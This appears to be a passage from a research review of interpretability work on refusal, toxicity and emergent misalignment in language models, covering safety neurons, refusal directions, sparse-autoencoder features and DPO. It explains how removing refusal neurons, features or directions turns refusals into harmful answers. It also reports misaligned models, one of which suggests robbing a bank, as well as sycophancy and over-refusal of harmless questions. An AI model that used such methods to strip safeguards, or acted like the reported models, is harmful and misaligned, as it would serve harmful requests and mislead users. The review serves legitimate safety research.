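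The whole-layer result is hard to reconcile with the description of the test. If a patch replaces the running vectors at every token position after layer 10 with those from the harmless run, every later layer receives the same input as in the harmless run. The output should then match the harmless run's, and the effect should be as large as possible, whichever layer is patched. Effects near or below zero imply that the patch did something else. The paired prompts may have had different numbers of tokens, or the researchers may have inserted activations from one layer into another, as some of their heat maps seem to show.

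The results for the bomb and book pair in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct don't settle what the late layers do. The effect was 0.11 at layer 20, 0.26 at layer 22 and −0.08 at layer 27, the last layer. The patch at layer 22 changed the model's top token from "calor" to "shelter". Ganguli and Moraffah describe this change as bypassing the model's safeguards, but neither word begins a refusal or a tutorial.

### Does a missing neuron effect mean a sparse cause?

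In their finest-grained test, Ganguli and Moraffah divided each MLP's vector into small blocks of adjacent numbers. A vector of 2,048 numbers, for example, gives 1,024 blocks of two. The effects were on the order of 0.0001, and in most models no layer stood out significantly. They take this to confirm that "a highly sparse set of neurons" is responsible, because layers and MLPs had significant effects but individual neurons did not.

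This inference doesn't follow. Suppose a late MLP has an effect of 0.15. If all 1,024 blocks contribute equally, each has an effect of about 0.00015, the size Ganguli and Moraffah report. If ten blocks independently produce the whole effect, each should have an effect of about 0.015, a hundred times larger, and testing blocks individually should reveal them. Finding no such blocks is, if anything, evidence for a diffuse cause.

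A sparse cause could still escape the test in a few ways:

- The important blocks may be redundant.
- They may matter only in combination.
- Averaging may hide them. Ten blocks at 0.015 and 1,014 at zero have the same average as 1,024 blocks at 0.00015, and the published graph shows averages for each layer.

Another problem is that the blocks, judging by their formula, are slices of the MLP's output and not groups of MLP neurons. Each MLP neuron adds a whole vector to that output, so even a single decisive neuron would spread its effect thinly over nearly every block. The result could come from one neuron or from thousands. Vig and colleagues used a more informative test, patching larger and larger groups of units until they matched the full effect.

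### Safety neurons and the wording of a refusal

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), Jianhui Chen and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity differs between models with and without safety training. They recovered roughly 90% of the gain in safety by copying the activations of about 5% of the neurons from the safety-trained models into the others.

More recent work reports much smaller sets. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, start from the first token of the answer, which often reveals whether a model will refuse or comply, agree or disagree. They define a score F as the average logit of words that open one kind of answer minus the average logit of words that open the other. They then run each prompt in two versions, for example with a false premise and with a true one, and rank every MLP neuron by

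I = c × Δa

where Δa is how much the neuron's activation changes between the versions and c is how much each unit of activation adds directly to F. A neuron with c = 0.2 whose activation rises by 3 contributes 0.6. This ranking only suggests candidates, so the researchers then remove or copy the top neurons to see whether they matter.

In Qwen3-4B, the researchers found 50 neurons linked to refusal out of 350,208 (0.014%), all in the last seven of the model's 36 layers. Removing them cut the refusal score by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the score by 0.2%. Copying the 50 neurons' activity from harmful prompts into harmless ones made the model refuse all six harmless requests tested. These neurons are therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for starting a refusal.

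However, the removal mostly changed the wording of the model's answers. Liu and colleagues tested 520 harmful requests, and the form of the answer changed in about 80% of them. In 296 cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical, and still didn't help. Another 96 answers were unclear, and some of these began a story or an article on the topic. Only three answers counted as compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. The model still gave warnings even with 500 neurons removed, so most of what keeps it from helping lies outside the set.

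They also report a result that fits poorly with this. On the 16 original prompts, removing the same number of neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. But that test limited answers to 60 tokens and may have counted any answer that didn't open with a refusal as compliance. The larger test is better evidence of what the neurons do because it separates warnings from actual help.

Summaries can easily lose this distinction. The three researchers work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose research arm, Unit 42, published an account that gives the 80% figure but leaves out the three cases of compliance. A reader could easily conclude that only those 50 neurons keep the model from giving harmful answers.

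The number 50 also depends on which output is measured. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues repeated the search for each of the first few tokens of a refusal, and the resulting sets of 50 neurons shared only one to five, so a whole refusal involves more neurons than its first token does. *Redefining Experts*, a paper on reducing toxic output, raises the related concern that methods which adjust individual neurons are unstable and depend on context.

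Results also differ between models. Removing the top 50 neurons cut the refusal score by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Part of this difference may come from how the neurons were chosen. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing neurons chosen with a gradient method cut the score by 43%, compared with 30% for neurons chosen with the researchers' own method, so a weak result doesn't prove that refusal is diffuse in that model.

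### Sycophancy and behaviours without causal neurons

Liu and colleagues also tested sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B by having a user challenge its correct answers to 30 factual questions. The model abandoned 11 of the answers. After the researchers removed 20 neurons, it abandoned none, though with only 30 questions the true rate could still be as high as 10%. In the larger Qwen3-4B, removing 50 neurons lowered the rate from 60% to 17%, which suggests that sycophancy is less concentrated in that model.

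Removing these neurons also impaired useful correction. The smaller model normally corrects 52% of false claims in a user's first message. It corrected none of 200 such claims without ten of these neurons, and 88% when the activity of the ten was doubled. Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever has just been stated, which helps when the user's first message is wrong but hurts when the model's own answer was right. The set is sparse but cannot be separated from useful correction, much as in the deletion experiment by Shapira and colleagues.

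Here too, the neurons mainly affect the start of the response. When asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, the altered model agreed at first, but it still had the correct information and went on to explain that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France.

Liu and colleagues tested eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B and found neurons whose removal had an effect for only two of them, refusal and sycophancy. Removing the top 50 neurons made no difference to the other six: choosing between English and Chinese, factual recall, step-by-step reasoning, recognising mathematics, using tools and writing code. They propose that a behaviour depends on a few MLP neurons when later training works against a habit from pretraining, such as complying with every request. They argue that other behaviours spread through attention.

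The evidence for that second claim is mostly indirect, since it rests on removing MLP neurons and seeing no effect. This matters because a behaviour can be diffuse in MLP neurons but simple when measured in directions. For language choice, adding a single direction to the running vector in the middle layers switched the output from English to Chinese on 99% of prompts. The same method failed for mathematics, factual recall and code, which may be more distributed or may need a different kind of intervention.

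### Interactions between neurons

Scoring neurons separately works well only if their combined effect is close to the sum of their individual effects. Liu and colleagues found that this holds for the top refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B, where the two differed by about 2% on average. It does not hold for sycophancy in the smaller model, where removing one neuron changed the answer to one prompt and removing another changed two, but removing both changed five.

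Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, built a method around such interactions. For example, a model might multiply two activations, each equal to 3, to give 9. Raising either by 2 gives 15, a gain of 6. Raising both gives 25, a gain of 16, which is 4 more than the two separate gains combined. The extra 4 comes from the interaction, and testing one activation at a time cannot reveal it. The method therefore chooses a set of neurons, changes them, recalculates how much every neuron would now matter, and adjusts both the set and the strength of the changes over many rounds.

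The researchers tried it on 12 harmless tasks, such as translating a word into French or naming a country's capital, with prompts that never state the task. They changed numbers in the outputs of attention heads, not MLP neurons. Changing sets of 64 of these numbers, fewer than 0.1% of the candidates, raised average accuracy to between 86% and 98%, depending on the model and type of task. Without the repeated adjustment, sets of the same size reached only 53% to 74%.

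Small sets of neurons worked much better when the method could spread them over several layers, but with 64 or more neurons, a single layer was often enough. So a set in one layer and a set spread across many can both switch on the same behaviour, and finding one of them doesn't show which parts the model normally uses. Some of the selected neurons were also not specific to any one behaviour, since 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets in a separate test on 150 writing styles and topics. Ernst and colleagues did not test harmful behaviour, but their results are a reason to distrust rankings that ignore interactions.

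### Why the methods point to different depths

Claims about where harmful behaviour is located range from the first layers to the last. Classifiers trained on activations detect toxicity best in lower layers, and editing early MLPs in a large version of GPT-2 makes its output less toxic. But in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026), removing the toxicity-related part of the running vector worked best at the final layer.

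In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) locate the neurons important for refusal in the middle and upper layers. They looked for neurons that are more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and discarded those that also respond to ordinary test questions. As a defence, they held 2,500 of the selected neurons at the level typical of harmful requests, which makes the model refuse. When a detector decided whether to apply this defence, the average success rate of four attacks fell to 2% or less. Without the detector, Llama-3.1-8B also refused 31% of harmless questions, so the neurons' effect is not limited to harmful requests.

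| Study | Target | What the researchers measured | Main depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Gender bias | Effect of patching heads | Layers 4 and 5 of 12 |
| Zhao and colleagues (*Tripwire*) | Recognising and refusing harmful requests | Difference in activity at the end of the prompt | Layers 12 to 16 of 32 in Llama, 15 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B |
| Liu and colleagues | Opening of a refusal | Direct contribution to the first token | Layers 29 to 35 of 36 |
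| Ganguli and Moraffah | Harmful generation, as they describe it | Shift in the next-token distribution | Late layers, except the last |
| *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* | Toxic text | Toxicity of ten-token continuations | Final layer |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. The residual stream carries information forward, so a model can represent toxicity in its early layers and use that information in its late layers. Classifiers detect the representation, while interventions detect its effect on the output.

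Some measures also favour late layers by design. In perturbation probing, c counts only what a neuron adds directly to the output score, so an early neuron that works by activating later ones gets a low c, however important it is. Removing toxicity at the final layer is similarly favoured, because no later layer can reintroduce it. On Mistral-7B, smaller corrections across several layers reduced toxicity almost as much as one correction at the end, and did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The final layer is a convenient place to intervene, but that isn't evidence that toxicity originates there.

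The length of the output matters too. A late neuron can determine whether an answer opens with "I" or "Sure", but the substance of a harmful answer takes many more tokens. When Orgad and colleagues graded whole answers, no range covering fewer than half the layers accounted for the effect of their deletions.

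## What directions and learned features show about refusal

Testing neurons one at a time can miss a signal that many of them carry together. Much research on refusal therefore focuses on directions in the residual stream and, more recently, on features that sparse autoencoders learn from it.

### How researchers compute a direction

The usual method takes a difference of means. A researcher runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, records the running vector at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

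d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

r = d / |d|

|d| is the length of d, so r points the same way as d but has length 1. The score of a vector x along this direction is the dot product r·x, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The invented example below uses two-number vectors.

| Request | Vector | Score along r |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
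| Harmful 2 | (7, 6) | 9.0 |
| Harmless 1 | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Harmless 2 | (4, 0) | 2.4 |

The averages are (6, 5) and (3, 1), so d = (3, 4), its length is 5 and r = (0.6, 0.8). To test whether the direction matters, a researcher can add it to a vector or erase it. Adding d to the second harmless vector gives (7, 4), which scores 7.4 and looks like a harmful request. Erasing the direction sets the score to zero and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

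The method picks up any difference between the two sets of requests, including unintended ones. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the word or punctuation mark that ended the request explained the scores along a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. If harmful examples tend to end in a full stop and harmless ones in a question mark, a direction read at that token may partly measure punctuation. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* also warns about directions that rely on superficial word cues and look accurate until tested on a different kind of data.

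### One direction, but not necessarily few parts

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Erasing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

It is tempting to conclude that a handful of parts produce refusal, but a single direction can be the work of thousands of neurons. Since every part adds to the running vector, the score at any layer is a sum:

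r·x = r·(initial vector) + r·(output of part 1) + r·(output of part 2) + …

Suppose a harmful request raises the score by 5. One neuron could add all 5, or 10,000 neurons could add 0.0005 each. The direction would be the same either way, and erasing it throughout the network would cancel every contribution.

The project's history suggests that the parts of the model behind refusal are harder to pin down than the direction. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an earlier account of the work, says the researchers first looked for a refusal circuit made of neurons and attention heads. Activation patching and related methods gave them a rough outline but little insight, so they turned to directions. Some parts clearly matter, however. *Refusal mechanisms initial experiments with Llama 2 7b chat* describes a small set of attention heads that were sufficient to make Llama 2 7B Chat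 refuse harmless requests, though this doesn't show that refusal needs them.

### Cones and independent directions

A difference of means yields one direction per layer and position, so it can't show whether others would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal when added or erased but barely change the answers to harmless requests when erased. These directions had milder side effects than the difference-of-means direction. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Gemma-2-2B scored 55.8 normally, 47.8 with the difference-of-means direction erased and 51.4 with the new one erased.

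They then looked for whole regions of directions with the same effect. A cone is the set of all vectors

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ is zero or more

and the b's are directions at right angles to each other. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. The researchers require positive λ's because subtracting one refusal direction from another would set their effects against each other. They found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, although more of the directions in a cone worked poorly as its dimension increased. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones.

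Five directions at right angles are not necessarily five separate mechanisms. Suppose u and v are at right angles, and a neuron in layer 11 responds to u by writing v. Erasing u in layer 10 leaves v untouched in that layer but weakens it from layer 11 onwards. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this interference between their own direction and the difference-of-means one, so they set a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass if erasing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the running vector unchanged in every layer.

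Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that passed this test and still affected refusal, each usually weaker than the one before. In Gemma-2-2B, erasing more of them together had a larger effect, and erasing four or more had a larger effect than erasing the original single direction. This is decent evidence that refusal involves several mechanisms. However, they trained all the directions on the same target answers, which they had produced using the original direction, and they acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. A search for directions that can control refusal may also find some that the model rarely uses. They checked this for one direction and found prompts that lowered its activity, so the input can at least affect it.

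### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than danger, such as when a question is too vague, needs abilities the model lacks, or assumes the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between the directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Refusals based on safety or policy formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing ability or information formed another.

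Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often Gemma refused. The test set contained equal numbers of requests that the model normally refused and requests that it normally answered. With any one of the directions added, the model refused at least 92% of the harmful requests and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. The direction from questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it isn't human, and the direction from incomplete questions made it say briefly that it was confused.

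Joad and colleagues compare the directions to a single control knob. Part of the similarity in their effects comes from adding them so strongly that the model refuses nearly everything, although the researchers report much the same trade-off at lower strengths. The direction for incomplete questions was an exception in Qwen-7B-Chat, where adding it left the refusal rates at 50% and 47%, about the same as without it.

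Removing directions gave a less uniform picture. The table shows how many refusals of harmful requests disappeared in a test that pooled the categories.

| Direction removed | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (lowest to highest) | 0 to 14% | 14 to 39% | 1 to 74% |
| From a mixture of all 11 categories | 81% | 70% | 87% |

Joad and colleagues infer that the categories share a common component. The geometry partly supports this. If 11 directions of equal length all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other, their average has a similarity of about 0.74 with each one, so it is closer to each direction than any of the other directions are. But the results for single directions are puzzling. Removing the direction for general safety refusals, the closest to the one Arditi and colleagues used, eliminated only 2% of refusals in Gemma, yet elsewhere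 in the same study removing it suppresses most safety refusals.

To find what the categories have in common, the researchers used sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama. For each category, they picked the features that were active more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. A small core of features appeared across categories, while a larger set appeared in only one or a few, such as features linked to legal disclaimers. Different directions can then have the same effect because each is a different mixture of features that includes the core. A language model labelled the features, and it labelled some core features as being about harm in one dataset and about missing abilities in another.

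### Recognising harm without refusing

If a model refuses every harmful request in a sample and answers every harmless one, a difference of means can't separate recognition of harm from refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two using harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. In a presentation of the work, they report that the cosine similarity between the resulting directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

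Adding either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse. In one test, the model had to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction made it answer "Certainly" to harmless requests, but adding the refusal direction generally didn't.

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" is itself a kind of refusal word. The refusal direction might therefore simply favour that word, which would be little evidence about declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction probably does act in this shallow way. Their result for harmful requests supports this. Asked about making a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". A direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely. This fits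 with the neurons that Liu and colleagues found, which mostly affected how a refusal opened.

Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal representation of whether they were harmful. *HARC* (2026) treats this separation between recognising harm and refusing as a weakness. It proposes training that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that a model which recognises harm is more likely to refuse. Models may also represent harm along more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between types of risk than refusal directions do, and *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that the subcategories of harm don't share one direction.

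### Features that trigger refusal, and features that stay silent

Finding separate directions for harm and refusal does not show whether one signal drives the other. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they took the features closest to the refusal direction and selected those with the largest estimated effect on the start of a refusal. They called the features selected in all seven categories refusal features and the rest harm features.

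When the researchers suppressed the harm features, the activity of the refusal features fell by about half in both models. Suppressing a random set of features 100 times as large had much less effect. In Llama, rephrasing requests so that they got past the safeguard cut the activity of refusal features by 40% but that of harm features by only 10%, so the model still represented much of the harm. In Gemma, the activity of refusal features fell by 73% and that of harm features by 49%.

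This is good evidence for a link from harm features to refusal features, but the link explains only part of refusal. Half the activity of the refusal features remained even though the suppression pushed harm features below zero instead of just switching them off. Yeo and colleagues also named the features using a sorting rule, not by what the features mean. They would have counted a feature that responds to every kind of harmful request as a refusal feature, because it would appear in all seven categories.

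Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, studied the same two models and found far larger sets of features. They searched for features whose removal turned refusals into harmful answers on 861 requests, then pooled them across requests.

| Measurement | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features shared by seven categories (Yeo) | 7 | 10 |
| Fall in their activity after suppressing harm features | 48% | 51% |
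| Fall after suppressing random features | 5% | 19% |
| Features found by removal, all requests together (Prakash) | 2,538 | 110 |
| Of these, silent on the original requests | 1,656 | 77 |

The difference between 10 and 110 features in one model comes mostly from how the features were counted. Yeo and colleagues limited each set to 20 features and kept only those that every category shared. In the later study, Prakash and colleagues suggest that refusal is more diffuse in Gemma than in Llama, but this is uncertain because their search considered up to 20 times as many candidates per layer in Gemma. They considered fewer in Llama because its text became incoherent sooner.

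Removing silent features along with active ones turned more refusals into harmful answers. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, the number fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. This is surprising, because removing a feature that is already at zero should change nothing. The researchers conclude that some features stay dormant until others are removed and then take over, much as backup attention heads do. A method that ranks features by their activity on ordinary prompts would miss these dormant features.

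Some of Llama's dormant features may be a side effect of the intervention rather than a reserve safeguard. Roughly 72% of them became active on the marker that opens the text. Attention in these models only moves information forwards, so activity at that marker cannot depend on the request that follows. Yeo and colleagues excluded the same marker from their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large and it comes before any harmful content.

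The evidence is stronger in Gemma, where these features activated on a wider range of tokens. When the researchers artificially activated them and asked about the benefits of meditation, the model described meditation as potentially harmful, and with stronger activation it refused to answer. The same test in Llama produced garbled text containing the word "no".

The features in these sets are also hard to interpret. Removing the same number of random active features almost never affected refusal, so the sets are not arbitrary. But most of the features had labels about programming or punctuation, and human annotators who judged which harms a sample of Llama's features related to agreed with the activity-based labels only 13% of the time.

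### A late change at right angles to harm

Prakash and colleagues report that the vectors for harmful requests resemble the refusal direction from an early layer onward, and that the resemblance grows up to the layer where they measured the direction. This is roughly what a researcher might expect if refusal were one continuous signal. However, they computed the direction from refused harmful requests and matching harmless ones, so the growing signal could represent harm, refusal or both.

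Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied harm and refusal separately in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They computed a harm direction from harmful and harmless prompts. They also compared the model's internal state when it went on to refuse with its state when it complied.

Refused and accepted cases differed only weakly along the harm direction. The gap peaked in layer 9 at 0.95 standard deviations, enough to sort about 68% of cases correctly if both groups follow a bell curve. The overall change that accompanied refusal grew mostly in later layers, with its length rising from 2.2 in layer 4 to 13.7 in layer 11 and 81.7 in layer 18, the last. Some of this growth probably reflects the unusually large vectors in layer 18. The cosine similarity between this change and the harm direction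 never exceeded 0.10, so the two were nearly at right angles in every layer.

The two directions can be connected even though they are at right angles. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction in layer 10 at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously accepted, but only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Adding the harm direction worked well up to about layer 10 and much less well after that. Adding the direction of the late change rarely produced a refusal, though they tried this on only a handful of cases.

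Adding the harm direction in a single pass through the network, for one token, made refusal words more likely in layer 10, but the effect had faded by layer 14 and vanished by the output. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the decision to refuse develops while the model writes. A slight push towards harm changes the next few words of its reasoning, those words are fed back in at the first layer, and the effect builds up until the model refuses.

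The single-pass test may overstate this. Without any intervention, the probability of a refusal word at the output was around e^−38, which suggests that they measured at a point in the text where the model would hardly ever refuse. They also studied the build-up over time in only one model. In a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they again found a late layer that pushes towards refusal and a late attention part that pushes against it, but that model doesn't write out its reasoning, so they couldn't use it to test the claim about build-up.

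If the account is right, middle layers in such a model register harm along one direction and late layers write the refusal along another, with the model's own words forming part of the connection between them. A diagram of refusal as one signal rising through the layers would then be misleading. Comparisons between languages offer some support for separate stages. In layer 11, the harm direction was almost the same in English and in the Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the model often accepted requests in an Indian language that it refused in English.

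### Why refusal is a poor guide to harmful generation

Most of these studies compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. Neither group contains a harmful answer, and the researchers usually record the activations before the model starts writing. A part of the network that helps write malware or hate speech may be inactive in both groups, in which case the difference between their mean activations would miss it.

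When erasing a direction leads a model to give a harmful answer, the parts that write the answer must still be working. The result therefore shows that the model can generate harmful answers without the refusal direction, but not which parts it needs to do so. Searches for features are even more biased against finding those parts. Prakash and colleagues counted a removal as successful when a harmful answer appeared, so their method would have rejected any feature that the model needs to write one, and a search for harmful generation should keep those features. Refusal can therefore depend on the short run of layers that Orgad and colleagues found, even though harmful generation depends on weights in at least half the network.

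## What training changes: toxicity and emergent misalignment

Researchers who compare harmful requests with harmless ones mostly find the model's safeguard. They can also give the same prompts to two versions of a model that differ only in part of their training. Any difference in behaviour must then come from something that the training changed.

A researcher first looks for the weights, neurons or features that differ most between the original and trained models, then tests whether they affect the behaviour, for example by copying the changed activations into the original model. The test is essential because training also changes many things unrelated to the behaviour. For instance, a model trained on bad medical advice learns about medicine as well as learning to give bad advice. Comparing it with a model trained on good medical advice, instead of with the original, helps to exclude the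 changes that come from learning about medicine.

### Toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how training makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. This model has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. Each neuron adds m × v to the running vector x, where

m = σ(x·k)

Here k is the pattern the neuron responds to, v is the vector it writes, and σ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into negative numbers near zero. The researchers trained a classifier on about 560,000 online comments to find a toxic direction, and called a neuron toxic if its v pointed close to that direction. The v of one such neuron promotes swear words, and subtracting it from the running vector in the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

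Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights of the toxic neurons hardly changed. Tiny changes to other weights had shifted the running vector so that it matched the toxic neurons' k less well, which made those neurons less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the mechanism for toxic text and leaves it in place. When they amplified seven toxic neurons in the trained model, the score returned to 0.458.

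The toxic neurons are few, but Lee and colleagues say that the shift away from them comes from small changes to a great many neurons in earlier layers. They suspect that DPO spreads its changes this way because it penalises large departures from the original model.

### How much of the effect the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether quieting the toxic neurons accounts for the fall in toxicity. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, is one of the authors. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three newer models, and picked the 256 neurons in each model whose v best matched the toxic direction. In the original model, they set these neurons to the average activations they have after DPO and left everything else alone. The share of DPO's effect that this achieves is

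share = (T_original − T_patched) / (T_original − T_DPO)

where T is the toxicity score. For GPT-2 medium, this is (0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210), or 24%. The last column of the table shows a broader patch, explained below.

| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
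| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |

Yang and colleagues report that toxic neurons make up under 0.05% of all MLP neurons. That figure seems to describe a narrower set of 3 to 14 neurons in the newer models, chosen because their value vectors (v) promote recognisably toxic words. The 256 neurons make up 0.26% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium. The narrower sets explain even less of the effect, at most 2% in the newer models.

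The rest came from small shifts in activity across all the MLP neurons. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is m × (v·w), where w is the toxic direction. This invented example shows the four ways a small shift can lower that contribution.

| Neuron's vector | v·w | Activation m, before and after | Contribution, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.9 | 1.00 → 0.95 |
| Toxic | 0.5 | −0.2 → −0.3 | −0.10 → −0.15 |
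| Anti-toxic | −0.5 | 2.0 → 2.1 | −1.00 → −1.05 |
| Anti-toxic | −0.5 | −0.2 → −0.1 | 0.10 → 0.05 |

A neuron can contribute less toxicity after training without being a toxic neuron that has become less active. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), 52 to 58% of the neurons contributed less toxicity and the others contributed more, leaving a net reduction. When the researchers patched only the neurons that contributed less, toxicity fell about as much as it had after DPO. In two models it fell more, probably because the patch left out the neurons that contributed more toxicity after DPO.

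The researchers sort these neurons into four groups, which together cover more than half of the MLP neurons, so the effect is diffuse. They selected neurons whose contributions had fallen, which makes the success of the patch less surprising. A further experiment avoids that problem because it uses no activations from the trained models. The researchers raised or lowered the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, according to each neuron's v. This reduced Llama's toxicity to 0.241, the same level as after DPO, although the text matched reference passages somewhat less well.

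The two studies are compatible. Amplifying seven neurons makes the model toxic, so those neurons can produce toxicity when they are very active, but the patching test shows that DPO doesn't work mainly by making them less active.

### A persona feature in GPT-4o

Training can also make a model worse, as in emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 by training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that most of the effect disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course. The model therefore generalises something about the intention behind the code, rather than the code itself.

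Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree, so the loss of a learned tendency to refuse can't fully explain the effect.

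To find what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared the models in four steps:

1. Run the original and the misaligned model on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and record the average activity of every feature.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
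3. Steer the model with each feature, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the running vector at every token. Keep the features that cause the most misalignment in the original model while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent, and check that subtracting them reduces misalignment in the misaligned models.
4. Interpret the surviving features from the texts that activate them most.

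The strongest of the ten remaining features responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted character, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give cartoonishly villainous answers, while subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The change in its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the researchers' tests detected any misaligned answers.

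Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned a range of characters from its pretraining text, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give such advice. Those characters also behave badly in many other ways, which would explain why the training also causes other kinds of bad behaviour.

The other nine features mostly relate to sarcasm, satire and fiction, and they have different effects. The toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but doesn't make it state more falsehoods, whereas a sarcasm feature can. No single feature reproduced any misaligned model's pattern of bad behaviour. The autoencoder covered only one layer, so the study can't show how far the mechanism extends through the network.

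### Choosing features by their effect

A feature can become much more active after training without affecting the behaviour. For this reason, two of the researchers later replaced the first two steps. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used only the misaligned model and compared good and bad answers to the same prompt. They scored each feature by

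δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

where d is the feature's direction, a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to a. The score estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the feature returned to its average level. Orgad and colleagues used the same kind of estimate for weights.

Suppose feature A is 6 units above its average but has no effect on the answer, so g·d = 0. Feature B is 0.5 above its average, and its g·d = −1. Ranking by activity puts A first, but ranking by δ puts B first, because δ is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. The researchers computed δ for a misaligned and an acceptable answer to each prompt, took the difference, and averaged it over 35 pairs of answers. The 100 features with the highest averages included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 whose activity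 differed most.

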